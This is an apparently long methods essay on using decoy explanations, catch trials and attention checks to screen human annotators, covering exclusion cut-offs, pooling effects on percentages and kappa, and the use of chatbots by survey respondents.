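Psychologists have long combined real and fake items in this way to study people who exaggerate their knowledge. In *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Paulhus, Harms and colleagues gave 137 students a list of 150 names, events, products and other things, and asked them to rate their familiarity with each from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. Thirty of the items were foils, invented to look like the real ones. Students claimed some familiarity with 44% of the real items and 25% of the foils.

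In this technique, a hit is a claim to know a real item and a false alarm is a claim to know a foil, so accepting a foil counts as a false alarm, not a miss. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses similar definitions for people who accept correct and incorrect advice from an AI system. The choice doesn't affect d′, but it reverses the sign of c, so readers need to check which definition a study uses. The students' average rates give a d′ of about 0.5, far below the 2.4 in the study of story summaries. Plausible invented names are hard to recognise as fakes, so the low d′ doesn't show that the students were careless.

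Earlier researchers had often counted only the foils that people claimed to know. Paulhus and colleagues argue that this wastes information, because people who exaggerate do so about real items too. The foils were also only a fifth of the list, so a score based on them alone is less reliable. Using all the answers, they calculated separate scores for accuracy (d′) and bias (c), which a single score for foils would have mixed. People with higher accuracy tended to score higher on an intelligence test, and people with more bias tended to score higher for narcissism.

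In another experiment, researchers told some of the 239 students that the list contained items that didn't exist. Those students claimed less familiarity with the items, but the more narcissistic ones still claimed more than the others. Telling annotators about decoys might likewise make them all stricter without hiding the differences between them. Paulhus and colleagues caution that scores aren't comparable unless researchers warn everyone or no one.

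The over-claiming technique is a better guide to analysis than to how annotators behave. People may claim to know a famous poem in order to boast, but that usually isn't why they approve an explanation. In a preliminary study, Paulhus and a colleague reversed the rating scale for one subject and found that scores for that subject still matched scores for the others as closely as before. They concluded that over-claiming isn't simply acquiescence, and acquiescence is the tendency a decoy check most needs to detect.

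*Vocabulary overclaiming* raises two objections to such measures. People may claim to know more foils when the foils sound familiar, and they may claim to know real words that they don't know. The study therefore also tested people's actual vocabulary. Decoy checks have similar limits. The rejection rate depends on how plausible the decoys are, and an annotator's approval doesn't prove that a real explanation is sound.

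### The strongest conclusion from each pattern

All but the last two rows of the table assume that several annotators have judged many different decoys and many sound explanations, and that experts have checked both.

| Decoys | Sound explanations | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all rejected | Nearly all accepted | These annotators can tell this kind of bad explanation from a sound one. |
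| Nearly all rejected | Many rejected | The annotators are too suspicious. Their approval is good evidence that an explanation isn't this bad, but their rejection means little. |
| Many accepted | Nearly all accepted | The annotators are too lenient. Their rejection is good evidence of a fault, but their approval means little. |
| About half rejected | About half rejected | The answers contain no detectable information about quality. |
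| Most accepted | Most rejected | The annotators, or the researchers, have the labels the wrong way round. |
| Nearly all rejected | None included | The annotators are willing to reject explanations, but may reject sound ones just as readily. |
| Five of six answers are rejections | None included, but few real points rejected | The annotators didn't approve everything, and were readier to reject these decoys than the real points. |

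An approval is stronger evidence that an explanation is sound when annotators reject more of the decoys. As a rough example, suppose that a fifth of the real explanations were as bad as the decoys, and that annotators rejected 7.5% of the sound ones. If annotators reject 83% of the bad explanations, about 4% of those they approve will be bad. If they reject only 36%, the lower end of the exact interval, about 15% will be.

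## Deciding whether to exclude an annotator

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used catch trials to decide which annotators could keep working. The study gave 194 Mechanical Turk workers questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one, and writers had argued for each answer and picked snippets from the story as evidence. Workers had 90 seconds to look at the material, far too little to read a story of about 5,000 words.

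About 10% of the tasks were catch trials. When workers saw snippets, with or without arguments, the researchers made catch trials by taking an argument or snippets from another question about the same story and attaching them to the wrong answer. Anyone who read these mismatched decoys should have noticed that they had nothing to do with the question. When workers saw only the story, the catch trials were questions they could answer quickly, for example by searching for a quotation.

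The researchers barred from further tasks any worker who had done at least five catch trials in one version of the task and whose accuracy on the catch trials was below 60%. The median accuracy was 88.9%, and they barred 6.2% of workers.

### How often a cut-off makes mistakes

Three right answers out of five is exactly 60%, so at five trials the rule bars anyone with two or fewer. If a worker gets each trial right with probability p, and the trials are independent, the probability of being barred is

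(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴ + 10p²(1 − p)³.

The check would exclude about 1% of workers who are right 88.9% of the time, but only half of those who answer by flipping a coin.

Parrish and colleagues kept monitoring accuracy, so a worker who passed the early checks by lucky guessing could still fail later. If they applied the rule after every catch trial from the fifth onwards, only about 19% of workers who answer by coin flip would remain after ten catch trials. But the rule would also bar nearly 4% of workers who are right 88.9% of the time, because each new check is another chance for a good worker to fail through bad luck.

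A single check after more trials makes fewer mistakes, as long as the cut-off is sensible:

| Catch trials | Bar anyone below | Good workers barred (88.9% accurate) | Coin-flippers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 9.8% | 19% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.3% | 38% |
| 10 | 80% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 70% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 80% | 6.3% | 0.6% |

With five catch trials per worker, researchers have to choose between keeping many guessers and losing many good workers, but with 20 they can largely avoid both. If one task in ten is a catch trial, a worker needs about 50 tasks to reach five trials and about 200 to reach 20. A guesser would have answered about 45 real questions before the first check, and barring that person from new tasks doesn't remove those answers. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge this delay but don't consider it a serious problem, because they barred few workers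 and combined three workers' answers to each question.

On a Yes/No form, an annotator who approves everything fails any of these cut-offs. In the debate study, annotators could not approve everything, because choosing one answer meant rejecting the other.

Catch trials can also penalise workers for using a sensible strategy. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading. If a catch trial's only clue was an unrelated argument, these workers could have missed it while working honestly. Before excluding someone, researchers should check whether a strategy like this explains the person's wrong answers.

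In the 2025 study of story summaries, each annotator judged only two or three decoys on average, too few for any cut-off to work. Only one decoy was accepted, and even if the researchers knew who had accepted it, they would have had no good reason to exclude that person.

### What an average hides

A low average acceptance rate doesn't mean every annotator is careful. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, a Google study (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators reviewed errors that another person or a program had already marked in translations. They could delete, change or add marks. To test whether reviewers would trust the existing marks too much, the researchers planted false ones in one document for each of two language pairs.

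They put each false mark on one or two words that none of three earlier annotators had considered wrong, and labelled it a major error. They mixed the false marks with those of the annotator who had found the most errors in the document, which made the false ones less conspicuous. Keeping a false mark is much like approving a bad explanation, since both mean accepting something that a careful check would reject.

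| Language pair | Average share of false marks kept | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 12.8% | 8.8% |
| English to German | 24.8% | 13.5% |

Riley and colleagues had expected reviewers to keep almost none of the false marks. The averages are well above the medians because a few people kept far more than the rest, including one English-German reviewer who kept 78.8%. If all ten English-German reviewers worked on the document, excluding that person would lower the average from 24.8% to 18.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain that reviewer's rate, because every segment of 13 translations had a false mark.

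An average decoy acceptance rate of 25% could mean that each of ten annotators accepts a quarter of the decoys, or that two accept all of them and the other eight accept about 6% each. In the first case, researchers should probably improve the instructions, since excluding anyone would be arbitrary. In the second, they should look closely at the two annotators who accept every decoy. Reporting each annotator's rate, with the number of decoys it is based on, lets readers tell these cases apart.

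The reviewers did this kind of work regularly, so professional experience is no substitute for checking individuals.

### Comparing each annotator's scores

When annotators give scores, researchers can test whether each person scores degraded items below good ones. Ahsan and colleagues, who collected about a million ratings of translations into Indian languages, used a t-test, which checks whether the difference between two averages is larger than chance could easily produce. They dropped raters whose scores for good and bad translations didn't differ significantly.

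The researchers discarded the ratings of 84 raters who failed the check, which made up 14.6% of all ratings. They discarded a further 4.7% from eight people who failed another test by scoring repeated items differently the second time. These losses are modest for crowdsourced work; Ahsan and colleagues note that earlier evaluations for an annual machine translation conference had discarded up to 60% of ratings.

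Most of the 84 had abandoned the work early, and only 21 had rated more than 3,000 items. A careful rater who stops after 50 items may have seen only two or three bad translations, too few to show a significant difference, and would therefore fail. The consistency test has the opposite bias. It drops people only if their scores differ significantly, so someone who rates very little will probably pass. Researchers who use such tests should distinguish raters who gave too few answers to judge from raters who cannot tell good translations from bad.

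Haq and colleagues tested whether each crowdworker's scores differed more between a translation and a degraded copy of it than between two showings of the same translation. Only 42 of 225 workers passed with written translations, and 48 of 242 with spoken ones. The researchers discarded about four-fifths of the ratings and reran the rejected tasks with new workers.

Even the workers who passed the check ranked a human translation below every machine translation. Haq and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers prefer literal translations and mark down good ones that depart from the reference text. A check based on random word substitutions can't screen out workers with this preference, because someone can notice nonsense words and still dislike a free translation. Similarly, nonsensical decoy explanations don't exclude annotators who tend to accept fluent but wrong ones.

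### The case for exclusion, and the objections

Careless annotators hide real differences. Suppose researchers compare two models' explanations, and a share s of the answers has nothing to do with what the annotators saw. Then

observed difference = (1 − s) × true difference.

If 20% of annotators give answers that don't depend on the explanations, a gap of 10 percentage points in approval between two models shrinks to 8. Annotators who approve everything also inflate both models' scores, and a few of them can change the result of a majority vote. If researchers have good evidence that an annotator's answers contain no information about the explanations, keeping those answers makes the results worse.

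Excluding annotators means losing data. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024) discarded 113 of 273 submissions, or 41%. Their Mechanical Turk workers each read ten answers from an imaginary search assistant and, after each one, picked the best summary of it from three sentences. The researchers rejected anyone who got four or more wrong. Someone guessing at random would pass only about 2% of the time, and someone who picks the right summary 90% of the time would fail about 1% of the time. The rule was therefore a good way to catch guessers, and the high failure rate suggests that many workers were hardly reading.

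The choice of check can matter as much as the cut-off. In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) gave 564 top-rated workers three kinds of check in a survey that paid more than $22 an hour. Twenty-seven people finished implausibly fast, and 31 failed a logic check, which included statements such as preferring to eat fruit rather than paper. Another check, for honesty, required people to agree strongly that they had paid enough attention, and 94 failed it. Only six people failed all three checks, but 126 failed at least one, so the researchers could have excluded 1% of the sample or 22%, depending on the rule.

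Failing the honesty check is a poor reason to exclude an annotator. Modest people fail it if they choose "agree" instead of "strongly agree", and anyone who chooses "strongly agree" on every line at a plausible speed passes all three checks.

Some researchers exclude people because of their answers to real items. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, asked 175 people on Prolific to rate 30 explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will result in a goal. Each explanation showed how much features such as the distance to the goal had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could also flag features they thought the model had misused. The researchers dropped anyone who failed an attention check, gave every explanation the same rating or flagged nothing as incorrect, which left 149.

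An annotator who gives all 30 explanations the same score doesn't help rank them, so dropping that annotator does the ranking little harm. But the annotator may have thought all the explanations were fine. Flagging was also optional, so an annotator who flagged nothing had followed the instructions. If researchers want to know how many explanations people find acceptable, dropping annotators who found no fault makes the explanations look worse than they did to the whole group. If the study includes decoys, an annotator who approves all the real explanations but rejects the decoys should be kept.

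Exclusion can also change whom the sample represents. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) left attention checks out of the study in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, which had more than 29,000 British responses. They cite research showing that checks can leave young and less educated people underrepresented, and that some people deliberately fail checks because they find them controlling. Their participants read one short story and judged one statement about it, so a check would also have added a lot to a very short task. They did remove gibberish and machine-generated responses.

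Decoys should cause less resentment than instructions to press a particular button, because they look like ordinary work. But annotators who discover them may feel tricked. Telling annotators in general terms that some explanations are bad on purpose is more honest, although it may make everyone rate more strictly.

How much a changed sample matters depends on the research question. Researchers who want to know whether explanations are sound can't rely on an annotator who fails to recognise unsound ones, whatever that person's age or education. But in a study of how explanations affect the public, excluding people who find bad explanations convincing would make those explanations look less dangerous than they are, because such people are part of the public.

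### Exclusion after an experimental treatment

Excluding annotators can create a false result in an experiment that compares groups. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the treatment. If the treatment affects who passes the check, the groups may no longer be alike after exclusion.

Suppose two groups rate the same answer, each with a different version of an explanation, and each group has equal numbers of careful and hurried annotators. Careful annotators give the answer 2.5 out of 4 and hurried ones give it 3.5, whichever version they see. In the group with the shorter explanation, everyone passes the check and the average is 3.0. In the group with the longer one, half of the hurried annotators fail, and excluding them lowers the average to 2.83. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the longer explanation made people give lower ratings.

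The study by Łajewska and colleagues was open to this problem. They assigned workers to ten conditions, in which the answers could contain errors and the explanations could be accurate, misleading or absent. Workers got the summary question after seeing the answer, so it may have been harder in some conditions than in others. The researchers kept 16 people in each condition, but the number who failed may still have differed. This doesn't prove that the results are biased, but failure rates for each condition would help readers judge.

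Decoys can cause the same bias. If one group of annotators rates excellent explanations and another rates poor ones, a decoy will stand out more in the first group, so equally careful annotators could have different rejection rates. The safest remedy is to run the decoy check in a qualifying round, before assigning anyone to a group, and to exclude no one after that. This still changes the sample, but in the same way for both groups. Another option is to have every annotator rate explanations from all the models in random order, so that dropping someone removes ratings for every model.

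### Paying annotators and reporting exclusions

Whether to use someone's ratings and whether to pay for them are separate decisions. Haq and colleagues approved the work of 47 people in the written condition, although only 42 passed the statistical test. They looked at the score differences by hand before rejecting anyone's work. The standard for using data can reasonably be stricter than the standard for approving work, because a careful person can fail a check by bad luck.

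A crowdworker whose work is rejected can lose more than one payment. Workers need 49 approvals to make up for each rejection if they are to keep the usual approval rate of 98%. Łajewska and colleagues paid $4 for successful completion only. Their ten checks provided fairly strong evidence against workers who failed, but accepting two decoys out of three is not nearly enough reason to withhold an annotator's pay.

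Pay can also encourage careful work, but the work still needs to be checked. In the debate study, Parrish and colleagues tried to discourage guessing by paying workers 15 cents a task and another 40 cents for a right answer. A worker who spent 90 seconds on each task and was right 65% of the time averaged 41 cents a task, or $16.40 an hour. A guesser would average 35 cents a task but could finish each one in a few seconds. Guessing would therefore have paid much more per hour, and only the threat of being barred made it risky.

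Researchers who study explanations usually can't pay bonuses for right answers to real items, because they don't know the right answers. If they pay a bonus for rejecting decoys, they should pay the same for accepting gold questions with sound explanations. Otherwise annotators can earn more by rejecting everything.

Researchers should write down the exclusion rule before they see any results, including the minimum number of decoys and what counts as a rejection. If they choose a cut-off afterwards, they can try several and keep the one that gives the result they hoped for, perhaps without realising it. They should report how many annotators the rule removed and give the main results with and without those annotators.

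For example, suppose ten annotators approve 80% of the real explanations on average, and two of them approve everything, including the decoys. Without those two, the average is 75%. A reader who sees both figures knows that excluding them lowered the average by five percentage points. If excluding two annotators changes which of two models scores higher, the study can't support a firm conclusion about which is better.

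### When a language model answers for the annotator

All these rules assume that annotators answer the questions themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reported that an AI system passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. An exclusion rule based on such checks would keep nearly every submission from such a system and exclude some people who made honest mistakes.

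Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, accept that AI poses problems for surveys but object to calling it an existential threat. They distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for help, an AI agent that completes a survey after a person gives it a link, and an agent that operates a survey account with no person involved. In their view, Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey, which is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that monitors its members over time. They also object that nobody can check the results because Westwood withheld the code, though there are good reasons not to publish a tool for faking surveys.

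The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, so they have an interest in defending online platforms. Their main distinction is still sound, because showing that something is possible doesn't establish how often it happens.

Estimates of how many respondents are automated vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged between 11% and 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as automated, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than those of language models. The study found that differences in quality between human respondents on different kinds of platform were a much bigger problem than automation.

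Prolific funded that study and built its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). In a trial, the tool identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool. A tool with no false alarms in 124 cases could also still have a false-alarm rate of about 2.4%, so some or all of the detections on platforms with detection rates at or below 1% could be mistakes.

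*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. Between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. This suggests a problem on the worst platforms, but people are probably more attentive in front of a researcher than at home, so some of those who failed online may have been careless humans.

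Other studies have looked for people who get help from a chatbot. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy and, with their consent, recorded their typing and pasting. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, of using AI to help with written answers. They could not confirm their suspicions, but the gap between the platforms is too large to dismiss. They paid everyone, including the people they suspected.

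The most direct evidence of AI use by online research participants comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but only 1% of submissions involved it. This estimate may be too high for Prolific as a whole because the workers studied all used ChatGPT at least weekly, or too low because the researchers couldn't see any use of other chatbots.

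For decoy checks, the kinds of answers people got help with matter more than the average. About 53% of the AI-assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers. Prolific's optional detector for AI help covers only open-ended text, so it can't check a Yes or No about an explanation, which has no writing style to analyse. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision in studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI.

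A rejected decoy used to be fairly good evidence that a person had read it and compared it with the source, but now a language model may have done this instead. Current models can easily reject a decoy like the one about Ruth washing the cups, so an annotator who pastes every item into a chatbot can have a perfect rejection rate. Gold questions with sound explanations don't solve the problem, since the model will probably get those right too.

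Strict decoy rules can increase the share of AI answers in the data. Suppose ten of 100 annotators use a chatbot for everything and all ten pass. If 80% of the others pass, the chatbot users make up 12% of those who remain. If the decoys are so hard that only a quarter of the others pass, the share is 31%. The ratings would look more reliable after the exclusions, but nearly a third would come from chatbots, which may be rating another model's explanations or their own.

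Partial use is harder to deal with. In 40% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, the worker had sent ChatGPT only one message. Many people therefore seem to ask for help with a particular question and answer the rest themselves. If annotators do this when an item puzzles them, they are especially likely to paste a difficult decoy into a chatbot. Their success on decoys would then be a poor guide to how they judged the other items.

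Researchers can't reliably identify these annotators from their answers alone. Leib Litman, who has investigated survey fraud, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that apparent bots often turn out to be people abroad with weak English. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* reports that its authors had earlier suspected bots in one of their own Prolific datasets because of patterns in the response times, but now accept that those patterns weren't enough to establish it.

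Many researchers act on suspicion. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers in their crowdsourced data, 57% excluded them, 27% kept them with a label and 25% set them aside for separate analysis. About 39% rejected submissions, and 16% withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that acting on unreliable signals can punish honest workers and throw away good data.

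When the evidence against an annotator is weak, labelling the suspect answers and reporting results with and without them is better than refusing to pay. Researchers can also try to prevent AI use. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI use in the Prolific group that they had simply asked to avoid it, but this is weak evidence that asking works, because the group had only 50 people and there were few suspected cases on Prolific to begin with. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

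Records from many studies would be more useful than any check within one study. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and removing them would have cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A researcher who sees one submission from each worker has little chance of finding those 21, but a platform with thousands of submissions might find them. If a study depends on a few annotators reading stories closely, it may be worth the extra cost to watch them work or to hire people the researchers know.

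## Leaving decoy answers out of the reported results

Once researchers have decided which annotators to keep, they should normally leave those annotators' answers to the decoys out of the main results, even if every annotator rejected every decoy. The researchers wrote the decoys themselves, so a decoy marked WRONG is no evidence about the system that produced the real explanations.

Researchers can exclude a decoy's answers because of where the decoy came from without excluding any annotator for how they answered, and vice versa. Riley and colleagues kept the document with false error marks out of every other analysis, but they don't report excluding anyone, not even the reviewer who kept 78.8% of the false marks. *UniSumEval* (2024), a study of summaries, inserted a random sentence that was always factually incorrect and rejected submissions from annotators who failed the check. Rejecting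 a submission removes one person's labels for the real sentences, but removing the random sentence from everyone else's labels takes a separate step.

*Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) describes a survey that repeated some statements. The researchers used only the first answer to score a person's traits and the second only as a check. They excluded anyone whose two answers differed by at least two points more than twice. After all the checks, 307 of 339 respondents remained.

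Researchers can also keep participants who fail a check and adjust for the failure in the analysis. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), eight participants failed an attention check but had written substantive answers to the main task. The researchers kept them, added a variable for whether each participant had passed, and reran some of the analysis without the eight to see whether the results changed.

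### The effect on a percentage

Suppose annotators mark 8 of 100 real explanations WRONG. The researchers also collected six answers to decoys, five of them WRONG. If they pool everything, the rate becomes 13/106, or 12.3%, and the system looks half as bad again as it is. In general,

pooled rate = (1 − d) × real rate + d × rejection rate,

where d is the share of answers that concern decoys. The researchers choose d, so they would partly be choosing their own result. If six items in every 20 were decoys, as in the study of generated questions by Ji and colleagues, the same annotators and the same system would give a pooled rate of about 31%.

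Pooling can also create a difference between two systems that are equally good. If both have a real rate of 8%, but decoys make up 10% of the answers for one and 5% for the other, the pooled rates are about 16% and 12%. This false difference grows as annotators get better at rejecting decoys.

Subbiah and colleagues removed the decoy answers from the results they discuss. This mattered even though the decoys accounted for only six sets of labels, five marked entirely WRONG and one with no WRONG label. The reported percentages are consistent with 189 sets of labels from individual annotators, and adding the six would have raised the average share of WRONG points from 7.5% to 9.9%. The majority-vote figure, which is consistent with 82 explanations, would have risen from 0.56% to about 3% or 4%, depending on whether the majority rejected two of the decoys or all three. Claude's explanations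 would then have appeared to be wrong several times as often as the majority judged them to be.

### The effect on agreement

Decoys can distort an agreement coefficient far more than a percentage. Suppose two annotators each mark 8 of 100 real explanations WRONG, but only two of these are the same:

| | Second annotator: WRONG | Second annotator: not WRONG |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: WRONG | 2 | 6 |
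| First annotator: not WRONG | 6 | 86 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, so A is 0.88. Each uses WRONG 8% of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is

C = 0.08² + 0.92² = 0.8528,

and Cohen's kappa is

κ = (0.88 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.18.

Now add ten decoys that both annotators reject. They agree on 98 of 110 items, so A is 0.891, barely higher than before. But each now uses WRONG for 18 of the 110, and chance agreement falls to

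C = (18/110)² + (92/110)² = 0.726,

so that

κ = (0.891 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726) = 0.60.

Kappa has more than tripled, although the annotators' answers about the real explanations are the same. If one annotator had rejected all ten decoys and the other had accepted them all, kappa would have fallen to 0.06.

One argument for leaving the decoys in is that they supply more cases of the rare label, and kappa is often low when one label dominates. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with Krippendorff's alpha in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, where people recorded which details about annotators research papers reported. They attribute a negative alpha for annotators' nation of origin to the rarity of positive cases rather than to real disagreement. A researcher might therefore say that 0.60 is a fairer picture of the two annotators than 0.18.

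A kappa of 0.60, calculated with the decoys included, gives a fairer picture of whether both annotators can recognise nonsense. But researchers report agreement so that readers know how far to trust the labels on the real explanations. The annotators rejected 14 of those between them and agreed on only two, which a kappa of 0.60 would hide. Researchers who think the kappa without decoys is misleadingly low can report the plain percentage agreement beside it, along with the counts for the four combinations of accept and reject, and give the decoy results separately.

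### When the answers are part of the results

Some studies include bad explanations as a comparison condition. Ehsan and colleagues, for example, included random explanations of moves in *Frogger*, partly to measure how much better the network's explanations were, so they needed the ratings of both. The bad explanations still need their own row in the table, because averaging their ratings with the system's would be as misleading as it is for decoys.

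The same text can be a check in one study and a condition in another. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, describes both uses at WMT, an annual machine translation conference. Some of its evaluations used human translations as a quality check that annotators should have scored highly, while others ranked them alongside the machine translation systems. Researchers should decide whether decoy explanations are a check or a baseline before they see the ratings. Otherwise they could call the decoys a baseline if the decoys score badly, which makes the system look better, and only a check if the decoys score well.

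Answers to decoys are also results when the study is about the annotators. For Riley and colleagues, what reviewers did with the false marks was a finding in its own right. Besides the share that reviewers kept, they report how many they deleted and how many they only changed:

| Language pair | False marks deleted | False marks changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| English to German | 70.8% | 4.4% |

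A reviewer who changes a false mark instead of deleting it has noticed something but still leaves an error marked where there is none. The English-German rejection rate is 71% if only deletions count and 75% if changes count too. The paper gives the two figures separately, so readers can choose which to use.

In all other studies, researchers should report the rejection rate as a separate check, along with the number of answers it is based on. If they used the decoys to exclude people, they should calculate the rate both before and after the exclusions. Suppose ten annotators judge ten decoys each. Eight of them reject nine each, and the other two reject two each. The rejection rate is 76%, but it rises to 90% without the two who did badly. The higher figure describes the people whose ratings count, but it is slightly inflated because the researchers selected those people for their answers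 to the same decoys. New decoys would give a fairer estimate.

Researchers who leave decoy answers out of the reported results should still release them with the other data, with a column that identifies them, because someone may find a use for them. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, built part of their study on old quality checks from WMT. In some of the data released for 2019, Knowles found none of the check items that the organisers said they had included, and could only guess that someone had removed them before processing the scores.

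### Decoys that affect the real scores

Researchers can drop the decoys from the averages and still let them influence the results. At WMT, annotators score translations from 0 to 100, and some are stricter than others. To allow for this, the organisers convert each score x into a standardised score,

z = (x − mean) / SD,

using the mean and standard deviation of all of that annotator's scores. Knowles points out that "all" includes the degraded translations that serve as decoys, even though the organisers leave these out when they average the scores for each system.

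In one of Knowles's examples, an annotator gives scores of 0, 25, 50 and 75. If the 0 is for a decoy and is included in the calculation, the mean is 37.5, the standard deviation is 32.3, and the translation with a 50 gets a z-score of 0.39. Without the decoy, the mean is 50 and the same translation gets a z-score of 0. If everyone sees a similar share of decoys, most scores shift by similar amounts and the ranking of systems may not change much. In 2018, every annotator whose work passed the checks had scored some degraded translations, but the share of annotators who had scored any good human translations ranged from 4.9% to 98.8% across language pairs.

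The standard deviation causes a less obvious problem. Suppose two annotators both give one system 60 and another 80. One recognises a decoy and gives it 10, while the other misses it and gives it 70. After standardising, the gap between the systems is 0.55 for the annotator who caught the decoy (standard deviation 36) and 2 for the one who missed it (standard deviation 10). The careless annotator's opinion of the systems therefore counts for more than three times as much. The WMT organisers first discard work that fails their checks, which should remove the worst cases, and a real annotator has many more scores, so one decoy matters less. Still, calculating the mean and standard deviation from real items only is an easy way to avoid the problem. This is fairest if each annotator sees a similar mix of real items, since otherwise standardising can also remove genuine differences in quality.

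### Real items shown beside a decoy

A decoy can also change how annotators judge the items around it. Knowles and Lo looked at cases where annotators scored the same translated sentence twice, once after a normal translation of the preceding text and once after a degraded one. Scores tended to be slightly lower after the degraded translation.

If the decoy and the real item appear together, it is safest to leave both out. Riley and colleagues did this by setting aside the whole document in each language pair, including its genuine error marks. This removed one document of 25 in Chinese-English and one of 29 in English-German. The equivalent for explanations is to drop the whole list if any point in it is a decoy. An annotator who has just read that a counter in Ruth's bakery made the bus stop may well be suspicious of the sensible point below it.

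Researchers can keep the ratings of real items that come right after a decoy and check whether the results change without them. Dropping all these ratings would be excessive, because decoys at random positions affect all the systems about equally, and with one decoy in every ten items the researchers would lose about a tenth of their data.

Researchers can keep the answers an annotator gave before seeing the decoy. In the study of story summaries, annotators answered the questions about the claims before seeing the explanation, so researchers using this design can discard the label for a decoy explanation and keep the other answers.

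### Labels used to train a model

Researchers sometimes collect labels to train a model, for example one that recognises bad explanations. In the invented example with 100 real labels, 8 are WRONG. If the researchers leave the decoys in, 5 of the 13 WRONG labels, or 38%, are for nonsense they wrote themselves. The model might then learn to recognise their style of nonsense instead of the mistakes real systems make.

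Subbiah and colleagues got disappointing results from artificial training data, though the data didn't consist of decoys. They trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,000 claims that Claude had written to be either objective or debatable. On claims from real summaries, the model's balanced accuracy was 49.6%, no better than guessing, while Claude 3.5 reached 63.9% with only an instruction. Llama's smaller size may explain some of the gap, but the model clearly didn't learn to judge real claims from the artificial ones.

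Bad explanations are rare in some datasets, and a model needs examples of them. Researchers who add decoys for this reason should use the label they know to be right, not the annotators' answers, because training on a wrongly accepted decoy would teach the model to accept it too. They should also mark the decoys as artificial and keep them out of the test data, where they would make the model look better than it is.

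Another way to keep checks out of a dataset is to concentrate them in a training phase for annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected people's preferences for training language models, and 9.4% of the tasks in its annotators' training phase were attention tests. A group of tasks could move on to the main phase only after annotators had passed at least 85% of its tests. The researchers continued to review people's work after that, which was necessary because someone who is careful in training may not stay careful.

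### What a paper should disclose

Readers need the following to judge a decoy check:

- the full wording of every decoy, with the item it was attached to
- how many decoys there were, and how many real items
- where they appeared, and whether the order was random
- how many answers each decoy received and how many of these rejected it
- how many decoys each annotator judged and rejected
- what counted as a rejection
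- the rule for excluding annotators, when the researchers fixed it, and how many people it removed
- which results leave out the decoy answers, including any agreement coefficient or standardised score

Once researchers publish the wording of their decoys, they can't safely reuse them, because future annotators, or the chatbots they consult, may have seen them. This is a reason to delay publishing the wording until data collection is over, but not to withhold it permanently. Without it, readers can't tell whether the decoys that annotators rejected contained subtle errors or were gibberish.

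Most of this fits in a paragraph. An invented example:

> We wrote 30 decoys (Appendix B) and placed them at random among 300 real explanations. Each of ten annotators judged 15 decoys, so each decoy received five answers. They rejected the decoy in 132 of the 150 answers. Before collecting data, we decided to exclude anyone who rejected fewer than nine of their 15 decoys. This removed one annotator, who rejected four; the others rejected 128 of 135. Annotators approved 81% of real explanations, or 79% without the excluded annotator. All other figures, including kappa, omit the decoys.

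A table in the appendix could then give the results for each decoy and each annotator.

Few papers report even basic details of their quality control. For *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) read 171 papers that described experiments with crowdworkers. Among those that used gold questions, only 29.2% stated explicitly how they had set them up. Between 21.6% and 31.6% reported discarded data and excluded participants. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, only 6% of the 284 papers that the researchers read in full mentioned filtering the data, for example with attention checks, and 22% mentioned any procedure to ensure quality. Some of the others may have run checks without reporting them, but readers can't assume that they did.

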